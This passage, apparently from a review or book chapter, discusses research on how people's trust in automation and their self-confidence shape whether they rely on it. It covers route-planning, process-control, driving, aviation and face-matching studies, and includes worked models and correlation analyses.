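A central question for this group was whether the person should have the choice at all. Moray and colleagues concluded that automation must have final authority over decisions and actions when time is critical. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an engine that fails during take-off. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to abort and begin to brake. Inagaki used a probability model to show that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far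 below the speed at which stopping becomes unsafe, but that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at that speed and the pilot may hesitate.

The comparison hypothesis applies only where people have time to make a choice and the energy to act on it. Inagaki also cites a 1993 experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in which people who were tired from doing several tasks were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. If tiredness made them less sure of themselves, their relative trust would have risen and they should have used the automation more. But switching on automation also takes effort, which is not counted when self-confidence is subtracted from trust.

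### A route planner with two error rates

Route planning is a good task for testing the hypothesis because people can do it themselves and many have a fair idea of how good they are at it. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) had already suggested a role for self-confidence in a study of a vehicle navigation aid. When the aid made errors, drivers lost more trust in it and relied on it less in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one. But knowing a city makes a bad route easier to spot, as well as raising a driver's confidence.

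Peter de Vries, Cees Midden and Don Bouwhuis (2003), at Eindhoven University of Technology, had participants plan routes on a computer, partly by hand and partly with an automatic planner. To separate trust from self-confidence, the researchers independently varied whether participants saw few or many errors in each mode. Participants then chose between the two modes for each of six routes, and the researchers measured reliance by the number of times they chose automatic planning.

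People who had seen many automation errors trusted the planner less than those who had seen few. People whose manual routes had often failed had less self-confidence. Trust minus self-confidence strongly predicted how many of the six routes people gave to the planner.

The design can distinguish between explanations that the plant data could not. The invented percentages below show how often people would choose automatic planning if only trust mattered, if only self-confidence mattered, or if they compared the two.

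| Automation errors | Manual errors | Only trust matters | Only self-confidence matters | People compare the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Few | Many | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Many | Few | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Many | Many | 30% | 70% | 50% |

In the plants, a broken pump could lower trust and self-confidence together. Varying the errors separately lets one change without the other. If people are also assigned to the errors at random, those who simply like machines should be spread evenly across the four groups, so a difference between the groups must come from the errors.

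People using the route planner had fixed practice in both modes before they made their first choice. This removes another difficulty that arose in the plants, where operators' past choices affected what they learned about the controllers and themselves, and so shaped their later ratings.

Relative trust may be the same for people who saw both the automation and themselves make few errors and for people who saw both make many, though their situations are quite different. Lee, Gore and Campbell (1999) found that drivers who had little trust in automatic hazard signs and little confidence in themselves were in a double bind that increased their workload. Such drivers have no good option, while drivers who are confident in both can rely on either.

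### Did relative trust carry the effect of the errors?

The hypothesis describes a chain in which errors change people's ratings and the ratings change what they do. Errors might also affect the choice in other ways. For example, someone might avoid the planner because its last mistake was annoying, without having thought about which of them was better. A mediation test estimates how much of the effect runs through relative trust. Let *X* be 1 for people who saw many automation errors and 0 for those who saw few, let *D* be relative trust, and let *Y* be the number of routes out of six given to the planner. The test uses two regressions:

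*D* = *i*₁ + *aX* + error

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c*′*X* + *bD* + error

The constants *i*₁ and *i*₂ are starting levels. The coefficient *a* is the effect of automation errors on relative trust, and *b* is the change in automatic choices for each extra point of relative trust among people who saw the same errors. The product *ab* is the part of the errors' effect on automatic choices that passes through relative trust, and *c*′ is the rest of that effect.

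Suppose that many automation errors lower relative trust by 2 points, and that each point of relative trust adds 0.75 automatic choices. Then *ab* is −1.5. If people who saw many errors made 2 fewer automatic choices in total, three quarters of the effect passed through relative trust and *c*′ is −0.5. If *c*′ were −2 and *ab* zero, the errors would still have lowered relative trust, but none of their effect on choices would have passed through it.

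De Vries and colleagues reported both links that such a chain needs, from errors to ratings and from ratings to choices, but the evidence for the first is much stronger. The experimenters decided which errors people saw in both manual and automated planning, so the effect of errors on ratings is causal. They did not control the ratings, so something else could influence both ratings and choices. For example, someone who enjoys reading maps may rate their own planning highly and also choose to plan by hand for fun. This would make *b* larger than the real effect of relative trust on choices, and *ab* would be too large as well.

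### A leaning towards manual planning

De Vries and colleagues also found signs that people tended to trust their own abilities more than the system's, which they called a fundamental bias. In the data that Gao and Lee later modelled, operators leaned towards automatic control, but their plant started each trial in automatic mode. The difference suggests that whether people favour themselves or the automation depends on the task and its default settings rather than on a fixed tendency.

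A bias of this kind can arise in two ways. People may rate themselves above the planner even though both have made the same number of errors. Their ratings would then be miscalibrated, but choosing manual planning would still fit the hypothesis. Or they may rate the two equally and still prefer to plan by hand, perhaps because they like being in control. Only the second case would count against the switching rule, because trust in the planner would have to clearly exceed self-confidence before people gave up the task. The distinction matters to designers because accurate information about error rates might correct the ratings but would do little to change a preference for manual planning.

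The experiment also gave people evidence that drivers seldom have, since a driver who follows a suggested route rarely finds out whether another would have been quicker. In a workshop paper from the same year, De Vries and Midden therefore tested how people come to trust a route planner when they do not learn how its routes turn out. They looked at two substitutes, other people's opinions of the planner and feedback on how it worked. De Vries and Midden returned to such second-hand information in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation* (2008). When second-hand information replaces experience, people may base their trust in the planner on others' opinions while basing their self-confidence on their own journeys. The two ratings may then differ simply because they are based on different evidence.

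### Manual first or automatic first

Moray and colleagues found that operators were more self-confident if they did the task manually before working with the automation than if they used the automation first. If trust were the same in both orders, starting manually would lower trust relative to self-confidence and so reduce use of the automation. With the route planner, however, trust minus self-confidence was lower among people who had started with the automatic planner. Patton presents the two findings as similar, but under the comparison hypothesis they imply different behaviour.

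Starting manually could raise both self-confidence, as in the heating system, and relative trust, as in the route planner, if it raises trust in the machine even more than self-confidence. For example, people who start manually might rate their self-confidence at 7 and their trust in the machine at 7, while those who start with the automation might rate them at 6 and 5. Relative trust would then be 0 for the first group and −1 for the second. This would happen if people who had struggled with the task themselves were more impressed by a machine that could do it.

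The tasks also differed in whether practice could improve results. Operators of the heating system could get better with practice and see their results improve. In the route planner, the experimenters controlled how often manual routes failed, so early manual practice could not improve people's record. Order was not the main question in either study, but Patton later made it one in a warehouse task.

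## How trust and self-confidence change over time

Operators do not always switch to manual control as soon as their trust in a controller drops below their self-confidence. The time series model from the 1994 experiment included a term for past use, which describes people's tendency to carry on as before but does not explain it. Gao and Lee tried to explain it by adapting decision field theory, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's 1993 account of how people choose under uncertainty.

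In decision field theory, people weighing two options keep shifting their attention between possible events. Each shift raises or lowers a running preference, and people choose once it passes a threshold. Gao and Lee give an example with made-up payoffs. If the automatic controller has a fault, relying on it loses 500 points and manual control gains 200. If a fault affects manual control, relying on the controller gains 500 and manual control loses 200. An operator who gives 40% of their attention to controller faults and 60% to manual faults values automatic control at 100 on average and manual control at −40, so their preference drifts towards automatic control. With the percentages reversed, it drifts towards manual control at the same rate.

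The original theory describes a single decision. Plant operators decide repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee extended the theory to include beliefs that carry over between decisions.

### A preference with a threshold

Gao and Lee's model starts with an operator's belief about how capable the controller is (*B*ₐ) and their belief about how capable they are by hand (*B*ₘ). While operators can see how well a mode of control works, each step moves their belief *B* about that mode towards its actual capability, *K*:

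*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + [*K*(*n* − 1) − *B*(*n* − 1)] / *b*₁

The constant *b*₁ is 1 if the display conveys capability perfectly, and higher if it does so poorly. Each step closes half of the gap between believed and actual capability when *b*₁ is 2, and a tenth when it is 10. When operators cannot see how a mode is working, their belief about it drifts back towards their initial belief.

Trust (*T*) and self-confidence (*C*) follow these beliefs with a delay, and the preference for automatic control (*P*) is the difference between them:

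*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₐ(*n*) + noise

*C*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*C*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₘ(*n*) + noise

*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *C*(*n*)

Putting the equations for trust and self-confidence into the last one gives:

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*P*(*n* − 1) + *s*[*B*ₐ(*n*) − *B*ₘ(*n*)] + noise

The constant *s* sets how much weight new information gets. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual when *P* falls below −*θ*, and one in manual mode switches to automatic when *P* rises above +*θ*. Between these thresholds, operators stay in their current mode.

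In these equations the preference is the same thing as relative trust, and the difference between the two beliefs pulls it up or down. The following example is simpler. It leaves out the noise, takes one step per trial, and uses relative trust as the pull, so that the preference can be set beside the ratings an operator might give:

new preference = 0.8 × old preference + 0.2 × relative trust

The thresholds are +1 and −1. The operator is in automatic mode with a preference of +1.5 when a fault lowers relative trust to −2, where it stays.

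| Trial after the fault | Calculation | New preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 1.50 − 0.4 | +0.80 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.4 | +0.24 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.24 − 0.4 | −0.21 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.8 × −0.21 − 0.4 | −0.57 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.8 × −0.57 − 0.4 | −0.85 | Automatic |
| 6 | 0.8 × −0.85 − 0.4 | −1.08 | Manual |

The operator trusts the controller less than themselves from the first trial but keeps using it for five trials. If a repair then raised relative trust to +2, they would take another six trials to switch back. If the fault had lowered relative trust only to −0.8, the preference would have settled at −0.8 and the operator would never have switched. An operator with the same ratings who was already working manually would have continued to do so. Operators with the same relative trust can therefore use different modes, depending on which one they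 were using before.

### What the fit depends on

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from See's 2002 experiment with the Pasteurizer II plant. Each of 24 operators completed 38 four-minute trials over three days, with faults in automatic or manual control that grew from trial to trial. Some operators heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. But Gao and Lee chose the model's constants partly to fit the same data, so these percentages do not measure how well it would predict the behavior of new operators.

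Changing one constant at a time shows which parts of the model matter. In the condition with the best fit, 79%, the threshold was 0.27. Lowering it to zero, so that operators switched exactly where trust equalled self-confidence, reduced the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators kept swapping modes within a trial, while the real ones mostly spent a whole trial in one mode. Raising it to 0.7 reduced the fit to 4%, because the simulated operators then never changed their first choice. Removing the delay in trust and self-confidence, by setting *s* to 1, reduced the fit only to 77%. Some delay remained because beliefs still took time to catch up with the facts, but the threshold clearly affected the fit more.

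The model may also explain why people return quickly to some repaired machines and slowly to others. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to automation sooner if they could see its performance while working manually. Air traffic controllers, for example, can watch how a radar performs even when they do not accept its information, but a person sorting papers by hand cannot tell whether the photocopier's automatic sorter works again. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may be why trust in the pump did not fully recover in the 1992 plant experiment, whereas Riley's participants went back to automation as soon as it recovered.

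Trust and self-confidence have separate equations in this model, but the operator's choices connect them. In See's data, self-confidence rose markedly when operators ran the plant by hand during faults in the automation. A fault can therefore lower trust relative to self-confidence in two ways, first by reducing trust and then by giving the operator practice that raises self-confidence.

A model of reliance can also use a trust threshold without any measure of self-confidence. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) modelled 16 people in a driving simulator who could switch an automated system on and off while driving through construction zones. In the model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the system if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough.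 Trust, perceived risk or both drove most participants' choices, and workload mattered for only one participant. If a driver's self-confidence stays constant over a short drive, a fixed trust threshold has the same effect as comparing trust with self-confidence. The drivers rated their own ability before the main drive, but Jeevanandam and Jain did not use these ratings in the model, so the model cannot show whether confident drivers needed more trust before they switched the system on.

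### A model that links trust and self-confidence

*A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) presents a model in which trust and self-confidence can directly affect each other. The data came from 340 people in the United States who steered a penguin past six obstacles in an online game. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse. A weaker response helped players who overreacted but hindered those who already steered well. The strength of the assistance changed after the fifth round. After every round, players rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100.

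The model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either high or low, and infers them from players' use of the assistant and their ratings of their own self-confidence. It estimates how likely players in each state are to use the assistant and to move to another state. The chance that trust will be high after the next round depends on current trust, current self-confidence, the assistant's setting, and whether the player's collisions and time went up or down. The model has 152 parameters.

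| Trust | Self-confidence | Choice under the comparison hypothesis | Estimated chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Manual | 10% |
| Low | Low | Depends on which is higher | 51% |
| High | Low | Assistant | 50% |
| High | High | Depends on which is higher | 89% |

According to the hypothesis, players with high trust and low self-confidence should use the assistant most. In the model, they use it only half the time, while those with high trust and high self-confidence nearly always use it. Williams and colleagues conclude that behaviour is less predictable when self-confidence is low.

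The players' own ratings only partly support this. Players who rated both their trust and their self-confidence highly did use the assistant often. But players who rated their trust highly used it often whatever their self-confidence, so the model's figure of 50% for high trust and low self-confidence looks doubtful. The model did not use trust ratings as data. Williams and colleagues labelled its states as high or low trust afterwards, partly by how often players in each state used the assistant. In the two states with low self-confidence, the rates were 51% and 50%, so they barely helped to distinguish low trust from high. Some of the estimated movements between states are also hard to believe. At the assistant's middle setting, the model implies that a player with low self-confidence whose collisions and time both kept getting worse would alternate between low and high trust on nearly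 every round.

Williams and colleagues also compared their model with relative trust as a predictor of use. Their measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen round with the assistant on than to one with it off. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The coupled model scored 0.72 and relative trust 0.58. (The model was about as good at predicting whether players' ratings were high or low, with 0.69 for trust and 0.62 for self-confidence.)

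Relative trust was therefore only a little better than chance in this game. But the comparison favours the coupled model, because it had 152 parameters fitted to these same players and relative trust had none. The test also pooled everyone's ratings, so a player who habitually gave high trust ratings but liked to play unaided would count against relative trust in every round. Relative trust was also tested without terms for individual bias or past use, which the 1994 time series model included.

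Each rating also helped predict the other. Among players with similar results and the same choice about the assistant, those who were 10 points more self-confident rated their trust 3.4 points higher on average, so their relative trust was 6.6 points lower rather than 10. This does not prove that self-confidence causes trust, since some people may choose high numbers for both. Trust was 29 points higher and self-confidence 5 points lower when the assistant was on. As in the plant experiments, people gave these ratings after acting, so the ratings may partly reflect their choices.

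The comparison hypothesis could still hold despite such links, because people could subtract one belief from the other even if the beliefs influence each other. But the links make it harder to predict what training or a redesign will do. Suppose that training raises operators' self-confidence by 10 points, and their trust rises by 3.4 as a result. A designer who treats the ratings as separate will expect relative trust to fall by 10 points, but it will fall by only 6.6. The high use among players who were high on both beliefs is more direct evidence against subtraction, because it suggests that the level of the two beliefs matters as well as the gap. But dividing each belief into only two states is too coarse to settle this, since a player who was "high" on both might still have a large gap, such as trust of 95 and self-confidence of 60.

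### When the machine's reliability changes

In Moray, Inagaki and Itoh's heating system, changing the automation's reliability changed trust but not self-confidence. Self-confidence may still affect how closely trust follows reliability. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people identified the dominant colour in images with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust declined in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. Trust did increase in a further experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%. The aid's reliability had more influence on trust when people were more self-confident.

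One possible reason is that people who are good at a task can check the advice. If a choice has two possible answers, the aid is right with probability *a*, the person is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). When the aid's accuracy improves from 50% to 100%, a person who is right 90% of the time sees agreement rise from 50% to 90%. A person who is right 60% of the time sees it rise only to 60%, so they have little evidence that the aid has improved.

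This explanation works only if confident people are more skilled, which they were not in Riley's game. How well people do on their own may also affect how they judge a machine's failure. Yang and colleagues found that a failure lowered trust marginally more when the person had got the answer right alone, though the difference was too small to be strong evidence.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured reliance directly in a similar task, whereas Rittenberg and colleagues inferred it from how well people performed. Participants decided whether an image had more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Reliance was the share of disagreements with the aid in which they switched to its answer. The aid's reliability again either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100%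 to 50%, over six blocks of 50 trials. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

Among the 80 people whose data Holland and colleagues analysed, neither trust nor self-confidence ratings changed reliably across the blocks in either group. Reliance rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid improved and fell by about 3 when it got worse. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone. On average, people changed how much they relied on the aid without a reliable change in relative trust, which is hard to reconcile even with the within-person version of the comparison hypothesis. The result is not conclusive, because averages can hide individuals whose ratings rose or fell with their reliance.

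People may have relied more on a better aid because of how sure they felt about particular images. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time. If the aid is right half the time, the person is wrong in 30% of their disagreements. If the aid is always right, the person is wrong in all of them. If people feel less sure about the images they get wrong, they will switch to the aid's answer more often as the aid improves, even if their general trust and self-confidence stay the same. Ratings taken every ten trials would not capture these differences in confidence between images.

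Participants in these colour experiments did not learn which answers were correct. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore told 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Participants' ratings still did not follow the aid's reliability. People whose aid was perfect at the start trusted it more throughout than people whose aid was initially right half the time, even though the two aids' reliabilities had swapped by the end. Self-confidence was similar in both groups.

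Inertia alone cannot easily explain this. If trust started at the reliability of the first block and each new trial had a weight of only 1%, trust in the improving aid would end at about 86 out of 100 and trust in the declining one at about 64. The groups should have switched order in the fifth block. A lasting first impression fits better. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people who start with a reliable aid stop evaluating it critically. They also infer that participants kept relying on the aid, because participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. But accuracy does not show whether reliance changed, because a person who follows a fixed share of the advice will also get more answers right when the advice improves.

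Drivers, too, may change their behaviour faster than their trust. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people used a simulated car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Under high risk, they trusted the car less, monitored it more and took control more often. When the automation failed, trust dropped at once and took time to recover fully, whereas monitoring rose as soon as the failure began and fell as soon as it ended. Gao and Lee's operators were slow to change modes, but drivers can look at the road more often without crossing a threshold, because they don't have to give up the automation to do so.

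Researchers studying cars of this kind also have to decide which ability people should rate. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) considers drivers' confidence in supervising the car, which is a different skill from driving it. Confidence in driving by hand gives people a reason to switch the automation off, but drivers who are confident in their monitoring might leave it on even when they do not fully trust it, because they expect to notice a failure in time.

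## Why trust ratings alone say little about use

Lee and Moray turned to self-confidence because trust alone did not explain what their operators did in one simulated plant. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of many kinds of automation and found only a weak link between how much people trust it and how much they use it. This is a problem for researchers who treat use as a measure of trust, and for designers who hope to change how people use a machine by changing how much they trust it.

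### Which studies counted

Patton's dissertation contains the first draft of the review. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for articles on trust combined with dependence, compliance or reliance. Articles qualified only if they reported both people's trust ratings and a record of what they did. The ratings could come from any questionnaire, completed at any time. Studies that inferred use from people's accuracy did not qualify.

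The search produced 14 articles on trust and use in general, four that varied workload and six that varied the automation's reliability. Patton left out many others because they did not report the necessary statistics.

Use can mean switching automation on or agreeing with its advice. Alarm researchers divide agreement into compliance, which is agreeing with the automation when it raises an alarm, and reliance, which is agreeing with it when it doesn't. A baggage screener complies by opening a bag because the scanner flagged it, and relies by letting an unflagged bag through. In this section, reliance has this narrower meaning only where it is contrasted with compliance.

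### An average correlation of 0.15

The average correlation between trust and use in Patton's results is 0.15, although the dissertation's discussion gives 0.13. The published article calls the average "quite low", and *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes it as not significant. At 0.15, trust explains about 2% of the variance in use. If both are normally distributed, a person with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of being an above-average user, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

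The 25 correlations behind this average range from −0.23 to 0.71. Two come from Muir and Moray's experiments, which had six people each; one is positive and the other negative. All three from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are negative, so operators who trusted the plant more used its automation slightly less. The table compares these with results from Wiczorek and Meyer and from two larger studies that Patton included, by Chien and colleagues (2020) and Huegli and colleagues (2022). The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true correlations that would fit the result.

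| Study | People | Behaviour | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray 1996 | 6 | Use | −0.16 | −0.86 to 0.75 |
| Muir and Moray 1996 | 6 | Use | 0.71 | −0.24 to 0.97 |
| Lee and Moray 1992 | 18 | Use | −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17 | About −0.6 to 0.3 for each |
| Wiczorek and Meyer 2019 | 80 | Reliance | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Chien and colleagues 2020, less automated | 360 | Compliance | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
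| Chien and colleagues 2020, more automated | 360 | Compliance | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Huegli and colleagues 2022 | 98 | Compliance | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |

With six people, even a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with no relation. Patton describes the average correlation of 0.15 as weighted, but it matches the unweighted average of the 25 correlations. Weighting them by number of people gives about 0.165. Chien and colleagues' five correlations carry half of that weight, and without them the weighted average falls to 0.10. Trust explains less than 3% of the variance in use by any of these averages.

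Only six of the review's 25 correlations are labelled as use, the category that includes switching automation on and off. These six average 0.04 when weighted by sample size, but they come from only about 50 people. The review therefore provides much more evidence on following advice than on the kind of choice Lee and Moray studied.

Patton averaged studies of monitoring separately. In those that tracked eye movements, people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that looking may therefore be a better behavioural sign of trust than use is, although this average rests on three correlations, one of them from six people.

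### Differences between people and differences between conditions

Trust and use tend to rise together when automation becomes more reliable. Patton found this in the studies that varied reliability, including one where only people's impression of the reliability had changed. Patton and Wickens later estimated that higher reliability increased trust about twice as much as use.

This can be true even when the correlation between trust ratings and use across people is near zero. In the invented example below, four operators work with an aid that is right 70% of the time, then one that is right 90% of the time.

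| Operator | Trust in the 70% aid | Use of the 70% aid | Trust in the 90% aid | Use of the 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% | 5 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 60% | 5 | 70% |
| C | 5 | 40% | 7 | 50% |
| D | 5 | 60% | 7 | 70% |

Every operator trusts the better aid more and uses it more. But C trusts each aid more than A does and uses it no more, and the same is true of D and B, so the correlation between trust and use across operators is zero for each aid. With the better aid, average trust is two standard deviations higher and average use is one higher, which gives the two-to-one ratio in the review. A researcher who pooled all eight pairs of figures would find a correlation of 0.32, due entirely to the change of aid.

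Designers can expect people to use a more reliable aid more and to report more trust in it. But individual operators' trust ratings are of little help in predicting which of them will ignore the aid.

Even when trust and use rise together, trust may not be the cause. Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on use, meaning that reliability seemed to affect use partly through trust. But Holland and colleagues found that people's use of advice changed with the aid's reliability while their trust ratings stayed flat, so trust cannot always explain why reliability affects use.

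### The missing comparison

The correlations in the review don't account for self-confidence. Under the comparison hypothesis, two people who trust an aid equally should rely on it differently if one is much more confident in their own ability.

Self-confidence could account for all the differences between the four invented operators. If A, B, C and D rate their self-confidence at 4, 2, 6 and 4 while working with the 70% aid, their relative trust (trust minus self-confidence) is −1, +1, −1 and +1. These values match their use exactly, although trust alone does not predict it.

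The example works because the operators who trust the aid more are also more self-confident, so the two ratings pull use in opposite directions. For every extra 10 points of self-confidence, trust in the example is 5 points higher on average. Williams and colleagues found a weaker link of the same kind in their penguin game, 3.4 points for every 10. If trust and self-confidence were unrelated, people who compared them would still tend to use automation more when they trusted it more, and the correlation between trust and use would be well above zero. (The face-matching study makes it possible to check this with real ratings.)

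The hypothesis therefore predicts a low correlation between trust and use under some conditions, but the correlation would also be low if neither trust nor self-confidence ratings were related to use. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure self-confidence and test whether trust relative to self-confidence predicts use better than trust alone. Because the average correlation was weak, Patton looked for other influences on use, then measured self-confidence in experiments with discretionary automation.

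### Other reasons for the low figure

The average correlation may be low partly because it combines different behaviours. Among Huegli and colleagues' 98 participants, trust correlated at −0.22 and −0.03 with compliance, but at 0.20 and 0.13 with reliance. Another study in Patton's table shows the same pattern, with −0.06 for compliance and 0.17 for reliance. Averaging such negative and positive correlations gives a result near zero.

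Agreement with an aid is also a poor measure of use when people can reach the same answer by themselves. If an aid with two possible answers is right 87% of the time, and a person who ignores it is right 80% of the time with independent errors, they will still agree in 72% of cases. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, explanations of an aid's advice raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but agreement was 86% without them and 88% with them. Coincidental agreement may have hidden some effect on use. However, explanations also made no difference to agreement on trials where the aid was wrong, when following its advice is easier to distinguish from good judgement.

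Kohn and colleagues counted more than 30 ways of measuring trust, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily spoil a validated questionnaire by altering it. Measurement error in either trust or use lowers the observed correlation between them. For example, if real differences between people made up only 60% of the variance in trust ratings and 70% of the variance in recorded use, and the rest were error, a true correlation of 0.23 would appear as 0.15.

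Participants in an experiment usually all work with the same aid, so their trust probably varies less than trust in automation does in everyday life. If it varies half as much, a correlation of 0.15 in the laboratory corresponds to about 0.29 in everyday life. Measurement error and this narrower range of trust could together reduce a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave more than four fifths of the variance in use unexplained.

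Small samples can explain the extreme values, but they explain the low average poorly, because chance raises some correlations and lowers others. They do not explain all of the spread either. Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 among 72 people, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.62. This interval does not overlap with Huegli and colleagues' interval of −0.40 to −0.02, so the link between trust and use probably differs from task to task. Selective reporting, if anything, makes the average too high. For example, Wiczorek and Meyer gave a figure for the significant correlation between trust and reliance, but not for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance.

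Whether trust ratings match use can also depend on when people give them. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), about 200 students decided whether to close a school because of snow. They had forecasts that pointed to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust on a six-point scale at three moments. The estimated effect of the higher reliability on trust was 0.01 points after students saw a forecast but before they decided, 0.19 once they knew how much snow had fallen, and 0.35 at the end of a block of ten forecasts. Only the last was significant. Students also followed the more reliable forecasts more often. A researcher with only the ratings from before each decision might conclude that higher reliability increased use but not trust, while one with only the end-of-block ratings would conclude that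 it increased both.

Trust ratings taken before people choose whether to use a system are the natural ones for predicting that choice. But *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that answering questions about trust changes how people then use an AI system. Ratings taken after the choice avoid this problem but, as in the plant experiments, may partly reflect what people have just done.

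### Later evidence from ship steering and aviation

Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship past another, using an aid that recommended which way to turn. The first of their two experiments produced the correlation of 0.45 mentioned above. They had already published those data in 2021, and the same figure appears in Patton's table, so it is not new evidence. The second experiment had 56 students, half of whom also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation. Trust correlated with compliance at 0.59 among those who saw it and 0.67 among the rest, explaining 35% and 45% of the variance.

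The relationship Pharmer and colleagues found is many times stronger than the average in the review, although they call it fairly weak because it leaves most of the variance unexplained. The questionnaire may partly explain its strength. At the end of the session, students answered whether they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Always", and then whether they had followed its advice. A student who had rejected half of the recommendations could hardly answer "Always" to the second question, and may have adjusted the first answer to match. Students also saw a score after every trial, so good results from following the aid could have increased both trust and compliance.

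Showing the aid's confidence had no significant effect on trust or compliance, but problem difficulty did affect compliance. Students followed the advice on 81% of the easy problems, 73% of the moderate ones and 64% of the hard ones. The aid was never wrong on the easy problems but was wrong on 41% of the hard ones, and Pharmer and colleagues think students complied less because these errors reduced their trust. They also suggest that students may have been overconfident about the hard problems. Either would lower trust relative to self-confidence, but the students rated their trust only once, at the end, and did not rate their self-confidence, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

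*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in how far dermatologists moved towards an AI system's advice, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators do four simulated flight tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. The aviators could switch automation on or off for each task, and a prompt suggested using it when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the trial. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand, and their trust in this system after each of four five-minute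 trials.

Neither rating predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt. The type of task significantly affected use, but the automation's reliability did not. Aviators switched automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Short cites a consistent 2025 study by Ku and colleagues, in which trust predicted use less well when workload was high.

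Finding no link with trust is weak evidence that there was none. With 17 people, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a study this size would miss a true correlation of 0.45 more than half the time. Repeated ratings help only somewhat, because they come from the same people.

The aviators also gave one trust rating for a system that they could switch on separately for four tasks. A single rating cannot explain why someone would automate resource management but handle communications by hand. The comparison hypothesis could explain this if aviators felt less able to manage resources by hand than to handle communications, or trusted the automation more with resource management. Ranes and colleagues did not collect self-confidence ratings for each task, so their data cannot show whether this was the reason.

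## Face matching with facial recognition software, and what subtracting two ratings does

Airports and banks often need someone to judge whether a photograph shows the person presenting it. On standard tests with unfamiliar faces, people typically misjudge 10% to 30% of the pairs of faces they compare. Good facial recognition software makes far fewer mistakes, but a human often has the final say. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*) tested whether people gain more from such software when their trust in it is higher relative to their self-confidence. They asked people to rate both before using the software, so the ratings could not reflect how well people had done with it.

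### A system that was right 95% of the time

The 160 participants, recruited online in the United States, saw 80 pairs of photographs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. Half of the pairs did. Participants judged the first 40 pairs without help. Carragher and colleagues then told them that a facial recognition system would be right 95% of the time, and showed them three examples of its answers, one of which was wrong. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were in their own face matching and how much they trusted the system's. For the other 40 pairs, they saw the system's answer ("same" or "different") below the photographs before giving their own. The system was simulated. Its answers came from a real algorithm, but the researchers added errors so that it was wrong on 2 of the 40 pairs.

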